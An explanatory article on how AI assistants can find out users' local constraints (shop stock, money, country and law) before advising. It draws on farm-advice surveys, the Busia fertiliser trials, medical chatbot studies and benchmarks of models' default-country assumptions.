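# How AI assistants can find out about local constraints before they recommend

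## What a missing feasibility constraint is

AI assistants built on large language models give practical advice on subjects such as farming, leases and illness. Some of this advice is correct but useless to the person who asked, because something about their situation stops them from following it. Nearby shops may not stock the recommended product, or the law in their country may forbid something that is legal elsewhere. Researchers study how an assistant can detect that its advice depends on such a fact, and how it can find out the fact before it recommends anything.

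Suppose a farmer writes that her maize leaves are turning yellow and asks what to apply. The assistant recommends urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, and explains how much to use and when. This advice is agronomically sound. The African Plant Nutrition Institute's *Nutrient Management Practices for Good Maize Yields* (2023), a poster for growers, lists yellowing lower leaves among the signs that maize lacks nitrogen. It recommends applying half the nitrogen as a blended fertiliser two weeks after planting and the rest as urea at six weeks, when the soil is moist. But no shop the farmer can reach sells urea, so she can't follow the assistant's advice.

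The poster could not account for what each village stocks either, so it puts the right rate between 60 and 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare and refers the grower to her local extension agent, an adviser who works with farmers. The agent settles the figure from her soil, her target yield and the nitrogen content of the fertilisers she can get. Nitrogen content matters a good deal because supplying 30 kg of nitrogen, half the lowest rate, takes 120 kg of a blend with 25% nitrogen but 200 kg of a blend with 15%, and the poster lists both.

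### Constraints, preferences and incomplete requests

A *feasibility constraint* is a fact about the user's situation that determines whether she can carry out a recommendation, such as the shop's lack of urea. A *preference* is what she would rather have among options she could carry out. If the shop stocked both urea and a blend, she might favour the blend because she had used it before. An assistant that recommended urea anyway would give her second-best advice, but she could still act on it.

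Price can be either a feasibility constraint or a matter of preference. A shopper can't buy a bag that costs more than all her cash and credit, but if she can afford it and thinks it's overpriced, turning it down is a preference. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice that loses sight of the user's goal, strictly defines a hard constraint as one where the goal "cannot work as stated for a specific, verifiable reason". Mere difficulty does not count. If a user has no savings, a reply that tells her to set aside money each month without saying how scores zero. A reply that mentions the obstacle and then dismisses it ("it won't be easy but") scores one point out of three. The benchmark's category is broader than feasibility because it includes dangerous or irrational goals, and dangerous advice can be feasible to follow.

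Requests can be incomplete in two ways that are easy to confuse. An *ambiguous request* has two or more possible meanings. If the farmer had written "What can I get for my maize now the leaves are yellow?", she might have been asking what treatment to buy or what price the crop would fetch. Her actual message has only one meaning, but it is an *underspecified request*, which means it omits information that the right answer depends on.

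*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification by the step at which each arises in solving a problem. The solver first turns the words into variables, rules that link them, known values and a target to work out. Ambiguity arises at this step, when the words can be read as more than one problem. The solver then works out the target. Underspecification arises here, when the problem is clear but the known values do not determine the answer. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has left. The rule is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ with *x*₁ = 1, and the solver cannot compute *y* without *x*₀, the number of eggs she started with.

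The maize question has the same structure. One variable is the cause of the yellowing, and the other is whether the shop has urea. If the plants lack nitrogen, the answer is urea if the shop has it and another source of nitrogen if it doesn't. If the field is waterlogged, the answer is drainage. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a request lacks by *k*, the smallest number of variables that are certain to settle the answer, whatever their values turn out to be. In this simplified version *k* is 2, but if the farmer's field is waterlogged, knowing the cause is enough and nobody needs to ask her about urea.

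The cause is on that list because maize can turn yellow for several reasons. *Field Corn Production Problems* (Wright, Rich and Small, 2003) traces general yellowing of the lower leaves to too little nitrogen or too much water, and yellowing of the upper leaves to a lack of sulphur. It warns that some problems look alike and that observation alone gives no definitive diagnosis. So the farmer's message lacks a diagnostic fact as well as a feasibility fact. The recommendation may be wrong without the diagnosis, and an agronomist who checked it might object. If only the fact about the shop is missing, the recommendation can still agree with every textbook, and an agronomist reading the exchange in another country would probably approve it.

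This makes a missing feasibility constraint hard to catch. Huang and colleagues point out that ambiguity is usually noticeable, because the competing readings are in the words. Underspecification has no such sign, and a model can produce a confident answer by filling in values that nobody gave it, without saying so. The urea answer depends on a *default assumption*, which is something the model assumes about the user when she has said nothing about it. Here, the model assumes that she lives near a shop that sells urea. If she then asks how to store the bags, that answer will depend on the same assumption. She may discover the assumption only when she reaches the shop.

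### Where the missing fact can be found

Sometimes the farmer's message implies a fact that it doesn't state. Suppose she adds that floods have cut the road to town for a month. She hasn't mentioned fertiliser, but a careful reader would doubt that the shop has had a delivery, and would also wonder about waterlogged roots. The assistant can reach that doubt without searching or asking her anything, by working out what its recommendation requires and comparing that with what she wrote. Deciding whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash takes the same kind of reasoning, because the car has to be there.

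She may also have mentioned the fact in an earlier conversation, say by complaining in April that the local dealer had stopped selling urea. The assistant should then rely on memory rather than ask her to repeat herself. It has to retrieve the remark, connect it with a new question that does not mention dealers, and allow for the remark's age, since the dealer may be selling urea again by June.

Other facts are stored in a tool or a database. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents, which are assistants that act through software, on 205 scenarios with requirements that the user never states but the agent can discover by looking. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space without saying which ones lack a backup. The agent can query the backup service before it deletes anything. *Agri-SAGE* (2026) describes an advisory system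 for farmers that retrieves practice guides from local agricultural universities, so that it recommends only inputs that farmers in the area can get and afford. These guides describe a region, so they cannot show whether a particular shop has an input in stock.

Only the user, or somebody near her, knows the remaining facts, such as whether the dealer will give her credit or whether a neighbour has half a bag to spare. The assistant needs to ask her a *clarifying question* about these before it commits to an answer. If she doesn't know either, the assistant can suggest that she ask the dealer before she pays for transport, or it can give a *conditional recommendation*, which names the fact it depends on and tells her what to do in each case. Some facts will stay unknown whatever anyone does. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves this out, since every problem in it can be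 solved by asking the right questions, and it treats every question as equally burdensome.

Which of these places holds a given fact can vary by area. Where dealers publish their stock, an assistant can look up whether urea is available, but in the next valley only the dealer may know. What an assistant should do therefore depends on which sources it can reach, and improving one skill does little for the others. Better search won't find what only the farmer can tell the assistant, and a model that has only learned to ask more questions will ask her about things already in the conversation.

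### Why people leave the fact out

Research on conversation suggests that the farmer's message was normal rather than careless. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people can coordinate on anything only by assuming a vast amount of *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they take each other to share. An extension agent standing in the field already shares a good deal with the farmer, because he can see the crop and probably knows the shop. People exchanging typed messages lack this shared physical setting, which Clark and Brennan call copresence. Of the seven media they compare, only face-to-face conversation has it.

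Speakers also try to say the right amount. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. The farmer follows the maxim, but she has to guess what the purpose requires, and most readers would find it odd if her message listed every shop, its stock and the state of the road. Clark and Brennan add that people try to minimise the work both sides do together, not just their own. It often takes less joint work to send an imperfect message and let the other person help repair it. The farmer's short message is therefore a sensible choice only if the listener will ask when something is missing.

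Her guess about what the assistant needs may also be biased. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, studied people who had to predict the judgments of others who knew less. First, 51 students estimated the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports that stopped short of the result. A second set of students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and traded assets that paid out whatever the first group had predicted on average. To price these correctly they had to ignore what they knew. They could not do so fully, and their prices fell between the first group's prediction and the truth. The paper expresses this as

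estimate = *w* × (forecast with the extra information) + (1 − *w*) × (forecast without it),

where *w* = 0 means no bias and *w* = 1 means treating everyone else as equally well informed. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half. Telling people the right answer after each guess had little effect.

That experiment was about forecasting earnings, and nobody in it wrote a request, so applying its result to requests for advice is an inference. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) makes this inference when it suggests that users leave constraints implicit because they assume the model shares their context. The inference is plausible, and it fits the observation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) that omissions are not random, since people often leave out what seems obvious to them. If so, the facts most likely to go unmentioned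 are the settled ones that everybody in the village knows, which a model is also least likely to guess. Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that users may not know what information the task requires. A farmer who took the shop's stock for granted can answer a question about it at once, while one who never saw that it mattered may need to hear why the assistant is asking.

### Why the model answers anyway

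A good adviser would ask for details that a short message leaves out. Models seldom do. Zhang and colleagues found that seven models asked a question in fewer than 11% of the cases that called for one. They attribute much of this to post-training, in which developers adjust a model by showing it good replies and rewarding the kind they want. Much of that material consists of one message and one reply. If a grader compares a full fertiliser plan with the question "Which fertilisers does your shop sell?", the plan looks more helpful because the grader never sees the better plan that would have followed the farmer's answer. This explanation is credible, but the low rate of asking does not prove it by itself.

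Guesses are also right fairly often. Huang and colleagues gave one open model, Qwen3-30B, medical exam questions with most of the patient's details removed and did not let it ask for them. It still chose the right option roughly 60 to 70% of the time across three question sets, compared with 86 to 91% when it had the full details. Scoring only final answers therefore gives a model substantial credit for filling gaps with the most likely value. In many districts the shop most likely has urea, but the farmer in the example gets advice they can't follow because their shop doesn't.

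A model may also fail to notice that anything is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines how deep research agents, which search the web and write long answers, respond when a query leaves something out. They either answer without noticing the gap, notice it and state an assumption, or ask. Every agent tested most often answered without noticing. The paper suggests, charitably, that some of these gaps were mild enough for a plausible guess. Even a stated assumption, such as "This assumes you can buy urea nearby", would have helped the farmer a lot by telling her what to check before she set out.

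### Why an assistant cannot ask about everything

An assistant that tried to confirm every condition before recommending anything would never reach the advice, because the list of conditions has no natural end. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem* in *Circumscription* (1980). His example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. The same is true of fertilising maize. The farmer needs a shop that has urea, the money to pay for it, a way to get the bag home, dry storage, moist soil and so on.

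McCarthy's answer was that people assume a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it, and that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts at hand. He called the formal version of this rule circumscription. Unlike ordinary logic, circumscription allows a new fact to overturn a conclusion already reached. In a puzzle about rowing people across a river, learning that the boat leaks ruins the solution, even though it contradicts nothing in the text. Learning that no local shop sells urea ruins the assistant's recommendation in the same way.

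Puzzles are understood to leave out nothing relevant. McCarthy thought that somebody who met the travellers on a real river bank would treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis. In puzzles the rule is one of inference, "while in life it is a rule of conjecture". The problems in *QuestBench* are puzzles in this sense, since the model picks its question from a list that contains a correct one, but the farmer supplies no such list. McCarthy also thought that probabilities are not enough, because people settle on the normal case before they think of sea monsters, let alone the odds of meeting one. An assistant can weigh the chance that the shop has no urea only after it has thought of the shop.

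He wrote that a program that has made such a conjecture might act on it at once, or might be more cautious and look for further facts that would change the plan. An assistant has to be selective about what it checks. It makes sense to start with conditions that often fail and that make the advice useless when they do, and the stock of a village shop is a better candidate than most.

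## What goes wrong when advice cannot be carried out

Farmers who use AI advisers report failures like the one at the village shop. The most direct evidence comes from the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a Gates Foundation-funded project that built five AI advisers for small farms in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The survey firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 of their users. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50% of the farmers who had not applied the advice blamed unavailable inputs or lack of money. This figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the farmers who did apply the advice.

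That is half of the farmers who didn't act, not half of the 800 surveyed, and Collis and colleagues don't report how many didn't act. If three in ten had not acted, for instance, the half would be 15% of everyone surveyed. The figure also combines two obstacles that call for different help, a dealer with no urea and a farmer with no cash. And it doesn't show how many farmers would have benefited from being asked about these obstacles. Some might have mentioned their budget and received a cheaper recommendation, while others would have answered and been no better off.

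The same users were generally pleased with the advisers. The share who would warmly recommend them exceeded the share who would not by an average of 60 percentage points, a much wider margin than for comparable digital services. *From waiting weeks to instant answers*, an article on BMZ Digital, a German government site about digital development, dates the survey to early 2025 and reports that some farmers found the advice helpful but lacked the inputs to act on it. A developer who looked only at satisfaction scores would have had little reason to suspect this problem.

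The result is unsurprising given how these advisers worked. Collis and colleagues trace an example question through the system. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, phones to ask when she should plant. Software transcribes her Swahili, translates it into English, identifies the question as being about beans and the weather, and fetches a forecast. A language model then finds the matching planting calendar and composes a reply, which she hears five to eight seconds later. The system does not check at any step in this example whether she has seed or can buy any. The project's advisers increasingly drew on soil maps and market prices as well as weather, but Collis and colleagues still list asking the user for missing information among the improvements they want from language models.

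### A second survey with a lower figure

A later survey of one of the five products, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), gives exact denominators and reports smaller numbers. It covered 450 Kenyan users of Farmer.Chat, interviewed by phone in July and August 2025. Seven in ten said they had applied the product's advice in the past 30 days. Of the 137 who had not and were asked why, 19% cited lack of money and 7% cited unavailable materials. Respondents could give several reasons, so these two account for at most about 36 people, or 26% of those who had not applied the advice and 8% of the whole sample.

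The gap between 26% and 50% has several possible explanations. The later survey left out Bihar and covered a single product. Its respondents were also unusually well educated, with 51% reporting that they had attended a university or polytechnic, compared with 30% in the AIEP survey. In addition, 71% of the farmers who hadn't acted said they planned to apply the advice later. Some may have been waiting for the right season, but a farmer waiting until she can afford fertiliser could give the same answer.

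60 Decibels also had analysts compare farmers' accounts of what they had done with the advice they had received, which is more informative than asking whether they had followed it. Interviewers saw each farmer's last three questions but not the replies. They reminded the farmer of one question and asked what she had done as a result. Among 282 farmers who had taken some action, 39% had done what Farmer.Chat recommended, 41% had partly done so and 20% had done something else. In one mismatch, Farmer.Chat had recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies and the farmer had bought pesticides.

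A partial match could mean that the farmer misunderstood the advice, disagreed with it or adapted it to what she could get. The survey does not separate these, and the last never shows up as a failure, because a farmer who buys the nearest available substitute counts as having acted on the advice. Whether the substitute is a good one depends on luck or on the dealer. One respondent asked for the app to "give alternatives in the information they provide", which would have helped in that situation. *Testing AI advisory services*, a Rural 21 magazine article on trials of the same product, describes reviewers who now check whether its recommendations reflect affordability, local supplies of inputs and the labour a farm has.

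### Accurate answers that did not fit the farm

Agricultural researchers noticed the problem soon after chatbots became popular. In work published in *Nature Food* in 2023, a team asked ChatGPT how Nigerian cassava farmers could control weeds. *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, written by Koo, Devare and King for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), calls the answers "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful". Some were too generic and omitted, for example, what to do at each stage of growth. Others recommended materials that the farmers might not be able to afford.

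Koo and colleagues do not count the unaffordable recommendations, and "might not be able to afford" is an expert's guess about farmers in general. The test also used a model that is now several generations old. Their study is still a clear early description of advice that passes an accuracy check but that farmers cannot carry out. Developers have been slow to measure whether farmers can follow the advice. In May 2026, Kpodo wrote in *Beyond the model* that most benchmarks for farm advisers still concentrate on technical scores such as accuracy.

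In *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, IFPRI researchers Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo later tested five models on questions about women farmers in India, who often have less access than men to land, credit and machinery. Three of the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro) explicitly acknowledged such barriers, but even these tended to suggest solutions without addressing what might stop a woman from using them. Claude, for instance, encouraged women to open bank accounts and apply for subsidies. Women make up barely 14% of landowners in India's landowning rural households, so advice to seek credit or a subsidy may well fail if the lender or the scheme requires proof of title.

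One of the researchers' criticisms shows how hard it is to judge feasibility from outside. When asked about technology that would reduce women's workload, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama 3.3 mostly recommended hand weeders and simple seed planters. Magalhaes and colleagues considered these outdated and would have preferred power weeders and motorised sprayers. In Nigeria, the complaint had been that the recommended materials cost too much. A woman who can't get a loan may be able to afford only the hand weeder, while a neighbour who can afford a power weeder would be poorly served by the cheaper tool. The test recorded only each model's first reply, so it can't show whether a model would have corrected itself once a woman described her circumstances.

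### Kenya's official fertiliser package

Human advisers made a closely related mistake long before chatbots. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended that maize farmers plant hybrid seed, add one fertiliser at planting and apply another, calcium ammonium nitrate, when the plants were knee high. It based this advice on results from experimental farms, where fertiliser and hybrid seed had raised yields by 40% to 100%. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson tested the package on ordinary farms in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya (*How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, 2008).

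They ran six trials over three years, beginning in July 2000, with farmers chosen at random from lists of parents at local schools. On each farm a field officer marked out three small adjacent plots. In the first trials, one plot received only the later dose of fertiliser, another received the full official package and the third was farmed as usual. A random draw decided which plot got which treatment. A charity paid for the inputs, helped apply them and weighed the harvest. Later trials varied the dose, because officials recommended one teaspoon per planting hole while some extension agents recommended half that.

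The researchers then calculated the return over the season:

return = (value of the extra maize − cost of the inputs) ÷ cost of the inputs.

| Treatment | Plots | Mean rise in yield | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter teaspoon | 112 | 28% | 4.8% | −27.7% |
| Half teaspoon | 202 | 48% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| One teaspoon | 274 | 63% | −10.8% | −16.9% |
| Full official package | 85 | 91% | −38.9% | −49.4% |

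The ministry's package nearly doubled the harvest, but for every 100 shillings spent on inputs, the average plot produced only about 61 shillings' worth of extra maize. Half a teaspoon of fertiliser without the hybrid seed produced 136 shillings' worth for the same spending, an annualised profit of 69.5%. Duflo and colleagues valued the maize at the high price it reaches just before the next harvest, so a farmer who sold straight away would have earned less. They concluded that the official recommendations "are not adapted to many farmers in the region", although the package might be profitable for farmers who could supply other complementary inputs.

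A farmer with enough money could have bought the package and followed it, so this isn't strictly a feasibility failure. As in the urea example, though, the advice depended on conditions that had not been checked on the farms where people would use it. A poor farmer also has a harder time recovering from a purchase that loses 39%.

Asking each farmer about her circumstances would probably not have helped much. Duflo and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted who would profit from fertiliser, including education, land owned, income and previous use of fertiliser. Together with location, these explained only 8% of the variation in returns, although measurements from such small plots are noisy, so they may have missed real differences between farms. The useful discovery, that half the official dose made money on average across the district, came from a field trial and could not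 have come from asking farmers.

### Medical advice and what users leave out

A randomised experiment shows how much can go wrong when people seek medical advice from a language model, even one that can produce the right answer. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They had to list the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

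When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Missing information accounts for only part of the fall from 95% to 34%. Bean and colleagues also found that a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. So roughly 26 percentage points of the fall came before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 came afterwards, when users left the condition out of their own answers. Facts that users omitted can directly explain only the earlier loss. They may have contributed to the later one too, since fewer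 facts leave more conditions possible. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34% were correct, and users were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

Even the earlier loss had other causes. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and in the other nine the user added none. The models also made mistakes with the information they had. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

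The missing facts in this experiment were mostly symptoms, not feasibility constraints. Nobody had to find transport at midnight or pay for a prescription. One conversation did contain a feasibility failure. The model recommended an incomplete American phone number and then Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, to a participant in the UK. Legal advice can fail in the same way when a model applies another country's law.

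The data date from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger than the three in the experiment. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it. They also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their scores on individual scenarios did not predict people's scores.

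### How medical studies score local resources

Two recent African studies come closer to testing whether medical advice suits the place where it will be used. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts for *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Five models and a group of local doctors and nurses answered them, and senior clinicians scored the answers to a random sample of about 500 questions. Every model outscored the local doctors and nurses, and the best two, Gemini-2 and GPT-4o, averaged about 4.5 out of 5.

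The scoring covered local resources only as part of one item out of eleven, which was whether the answer took account of "regional, cultural and resource-specific factors" relevant to Rwanda. An answer that respected local custom but recommended a drug the clinic had run out of could still score well on that item, because the raters had no way to check the clinic's stock. Rutunda and colleagues had also removed much of the difficulty an assistant faces with an ordinary user. They trained the health workers to include everything an expert would need, and nurses then rejected 1,534 of the original 7,143 questions. Insufficient information was one of the grounds for rejection, although the nurses didn't record how often they used it. Each model answered a single message and could not ask questions.

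In a similar study in Kenya, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) point out that correct treatment advice is not relevant if a rural clinic doesn't have the drug. They tested five models on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. The family doctors who scored the answers gave OpenAI's o3 an average of 4.86 out of 5 for regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, and gave Kenyan clinicians 4.33. The gap was much wider for following medical guidelines, where o3 averaged 4.72 and the clinicians 2.86.

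The high marks for local fit are encouraging, but they were partly due to the prompt, which told each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. A nurse using an ordinary chatbot may not give it either instruction. The family doctors, like the raters in Rwanda, were judging whether an answer looked suitable for a Kenyan clinic. They did not assess whether a particular clinic could carry it out on a particular day.

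### Three causes of failure

Suppose the farmer tells an interviewer that she didn't apply the recommended fertiliser because she couldn't afford it. The assistant may have had no information about her finances. It may have had that information and recommended the fertiliser anyway, or had it but had nothing feasible to offer her. She would give the same answer in all three cases, although each needs a different remedy.

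When advice fails because the assistant didn't know about a constraint, a clarifying question can fix the problem, provided that the farmer knows the answer and a better recommendation exists.

Some replies to the Indian questions named the barriers women face and then proposed solutions that ignored those barriers, so ignorance was not the cause. Asking more questions would do little to fix this. It might even make matters worse, because a farmer would spend time explaining that she has no land title and then get the same suggestion to apply for a loan. The model has to change its recommendation when it learns of a barrier.

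If a farmer has no feasible option, asking about her constraints won't create one, and neither will making better use of her answer. Collis and colleagues therefore argue that AI advisers will have to connect farmers with other services that ease their constraints. The assistant can still tell the farmer plainly that it has found nothing she can afford, which may save her a wasted journey. But it should be slow to conclude this, because what is feasible can depend on the time of year. In related experiments, when Duflo and colleagues offered farmers full-price fertiliser with free delivery just after harvest, the proportion using fertiliser rose by at least 33%. The same offer had no effect when they made it at the time the crop needed the fertiliser.

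Researchers could estimate how common each cause is by taking the questions of farmers who couldn't act, adding the constraint where it was missing, and running them through the model again. If the farmer could have followed the new advice, the model originally lacked information about the constraint. If the model repeats its recommendation, it is failing to account for the constraint. If neither the model nor a local agronomist can find an alternative, the farmer needs credit or a supplier more than a better chatbot. The AIEP figure of 50% has no such breakdown, but some of the data for one exists, because 60 Decibels has already matched Farmer.Chat users' questions with the replies they received and what they did next.

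## Checking which country the model has assumed

A tenant tells an assistant that her lease ended 45 days ago and her landlord still has her deposit. She asks how long he can keep it. In California the limit is 21 days, but other places have other rules. She hasn't said where the flat is, so any reply that gives her a number assumes a place. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) adapted the question from a Reddit post for *Place Matters*, which used 100 everyday legal problems to test chatbots on the law of three cities.

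A model that doesn't know where the user is still assumes a country when it answers. That assumption determines which statute it cites, which agency it tells a tenant to complain to and which products it expects shops to sell. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax guidance that applied American rules to Canadians. Such guidance may be entirely correct for the United States, so a Canadian reader has little reason to doubt it.

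### How often models give the American answer

One way to find a model's default country is to ask questions whose answers differ between countries and see which country's answer it gives. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues at Google Research (2026) did this in *Location Not Found* with 44 questions such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language, so Switzerland appears under both French and German. The resulting dataset, LocQA, has 2,156 question-answer pairs. The researchers gave 32 models each question alone, without indicating where the user was. The questions are underspecified because they omit the place, though the paper calls them ambiguous.

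Some American answers are also correct elsewhere, so simply counting them would exaggerate the bias. The US-bias measure therefore subtracts the matches that would occur by coincidence. For a single question it comes to

*b* = *u* − *m*/*n*,

where *u* is 1 if the reply includes the US answer and 0 if it doesn't, *n* is the number of locales for the language, and *m* is the number of those locales where the US answer is also the local one. A model's score in a language is the average of *b* over all the questions, and its overall score is the average over the 11 languages other than English.

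When asked in Korean for the user's international phone code, one model replied that it depends on the user's location and gave +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan. The reply includes the US code, so *u* = 1. LocQA has two Korean locales, North and South Korea, and neither uses +1, so *m*/*n* = 0/2 and *b* = 1, the highest possible value. A reply of "+82" alone would have scored 0. If a model is asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age and answers 21, *b* is at most 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, because 21 is the legal age in Indonesia as well as the United States, and Indonesia is one of the language's two locales.

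US answers appeared in 50% of replies, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence alone, so the average bias was 0.24. Bias scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

The 50% includes errors that vary widely in seriousness. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, as in the Korean example. Mor-Lan and colleagues call this intrusion, and it does little more than give the user an extra line to read. In another 8.7%, which they call selection, the model chose an answer that is correct in the United States and in some countries where the language is spoken, but not in others. For example, a Spanish speaker who asks for the emergency number and gets 911 has the right number for Mexico but not for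 Spain, which uses 112. In the worst category, erasure (6.5%), the American answer replaces the local one. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the US Constitution. Most of the remaining US answers were coincidental matches.

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which are trained further to follow requests. The tuned version had a higher US bias in every model family, and larger models had a higher bias than smaller ones. They call this a "Cultural Alignment Tax". But tuned models also listed more answers per question, and the increase in bias was closely correlated with the increase in answers (*r* = 0.95). Much of the added bias therefore seems to come from longer lists that include the United States. Tuning also made the models' answers more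 balanced between countries that share a language. A French speaker in Mali is probably better off with a list that includes Mali than with one confident answer for France.

A model that replied "Which country are you in?" to every question would score about −0.26 on this measure, because it would never give the US answer. A model that dodged every question would get the same score. LocQA can therefore show that a model has a default country, but not whether it responds well when a question doesn't name one.

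It also provides little information about the farmers in Kenya, because the annotators covered only countries with at least a million native speakers of each language. That leaves Kenya and Nigeria out of the English set, and none of the 12 languages is African. Among the countries covered, those with larger populations tend to get more than their share of answers. In French, models favoured France and neglected Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

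### How the language of a question changes the assumed country

LocQA leaves English out of its US-bias score. Wang and Suresh compared English directly with Mandarin Chinese, using 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave each prompt in both languages to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. In a third of the runs the model got no added instructions, in a third it was told to be helpful, direct and concise, and in a third it was told to give only its single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded which country the model had assumed in each. A reply that referred to the Internal Revenue Service, for example, counted as American even if it never named the United States.

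Pooling the seven models gives these shares, in per cent:

| Prompt | Instruction | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | None | 24 | 4 | 1 | 46 | 25 |
| English | Give one answer | 75 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Chinese | None | 1 | 51 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Chinese | Give one answer | 2 | 53 | 1 | 0 | 43 |

When told to give a single answer, models used an American framework for 74.5% of English prompts and a Chinese one for 53.3% of Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, they answered most English prompts by comparing countries or speaking generally, and adding it roughly tripled the American share. The Chinese share hardly changed, because models already assumed China about half the time. Telling a model to be direct and concise had much less effect than demanding one answer, so a developer can probably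 ask for brevity without making models much more likely to assume a country.

All seven models leaned towards the United States in English and towards China in Chinese, regardless of where they were developed. Under the one-answer instruction, the Chinese-developed models gave an American framework for 81% of English prompts, and the American-developed models did so for 70%.

The prompts were noun phrases, and people seeking help usually write more than that. A real question about unemployment insurance might mention a currency, a city or a former employer, any of which would narrow down the country. The study covers only two languages and relies mainly on one annotator, although a second person recoded 150 replies and agreed on 83% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Wang and Suresh caution that they can't separate the effect of language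 from that of translation or of hidden instructions that a provider may add. The Chinese prompts also used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script was a clue to the country.

Assuming that someone who writes in simplified Chinese lives in China is a reasonable first guess, since most such people do. But it fails for immigrants and international students, who often write in the language they find easiest and who most need help with unfamiliar rules. A Chinese student in Germany who asks about health insurance needs German rules. French is an official language in 29 countries, so a model that correctly guesses that the user lives in a French-speaking country still has to find out which one. Japanese is a better clue than either, but it also misleads when the writer lives abroad.

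Software can also remove the clue before the text reaches the model. The phone service that advised the Kenyan bean farmer first translated her Swahili into English, and models lean towards the United States in English. A service that works in one country can easily solve this by naming the country in the model's standing instructions.

Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) define the explicit–implicit localization gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. It is the probability that a model answers correctly when an English prompt names the place, minus the probability that it does so when the prompt is in the local language and doesn't name the place. A large gap means that the model has the local knowledge but doesn't use it unless the prompt names the place.

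### A scoring rule that accepts a stated assumption

Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots, and scored models' replies partly on whether they assumed a US setting without saying so. The scorer first checks the question for evidence of a country, such as a place name, or "NHS" for Britain. If there is none, the scorer checks the reply for signs of an American default, such as US agencies presented as the authorities or a US legal concept treated as universal. The reply fails if it contains such signs and doesn't make clear that they apply only to the United States.

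A reply therefore passes if it says prominently that its information is American, or if it tells the user to check local rules. The Korean phone-code reply, which got the worst possible mark in LocQA, would pass here because it began by saying that the answer depends on location. This rule is better for advice that people will act on because it penalises the hidden assumption that sends the tenant to the wrong statute. It can be too lenient, though, since a model could pass by labelling every answer "US rules", even if the answers were useless to a tenant in Nairobi.

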